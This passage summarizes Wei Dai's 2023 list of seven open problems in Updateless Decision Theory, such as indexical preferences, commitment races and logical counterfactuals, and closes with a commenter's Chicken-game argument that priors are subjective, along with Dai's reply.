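By 2023 Dai himself was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. In the early days, he recalls, it had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists seven:

- People seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT's utility function has no place for "me".
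- Commitment races extend to the order in which agents reason, and the obvious form of logical updatelessness is hard to make work.
- UDT turns disagreements about how likely you are to be one observer or another into differences of preference, and it is unclear where those preferences should come from.
- A few CDT agents hidden among many TDT or UDT agents do better than the majority in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.
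- Games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between CDT agents.
- UDT agents can read their own source code, but people can't, so it is unclear how people should reason about logical links between their choices and those of others.
- It is unclear how to define what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return, or whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

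He knew of no definitive solution to any of them. A researcher in the comments thought that recent mathematical work on learning agents supported the intuition behind UDT, and argued that no prior could be best for every agent. Any sensible driver in the game of Chicken will swerve to avoid a rock. If there were one ideal theory and prior, two drivers who followed it would have to act symmetrically, perhaps by tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. A rock would then do better against such a driver than another such driver would. On this view, an agent's prior is subjective, and different priors suit different worlds. Dai replied that he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary.
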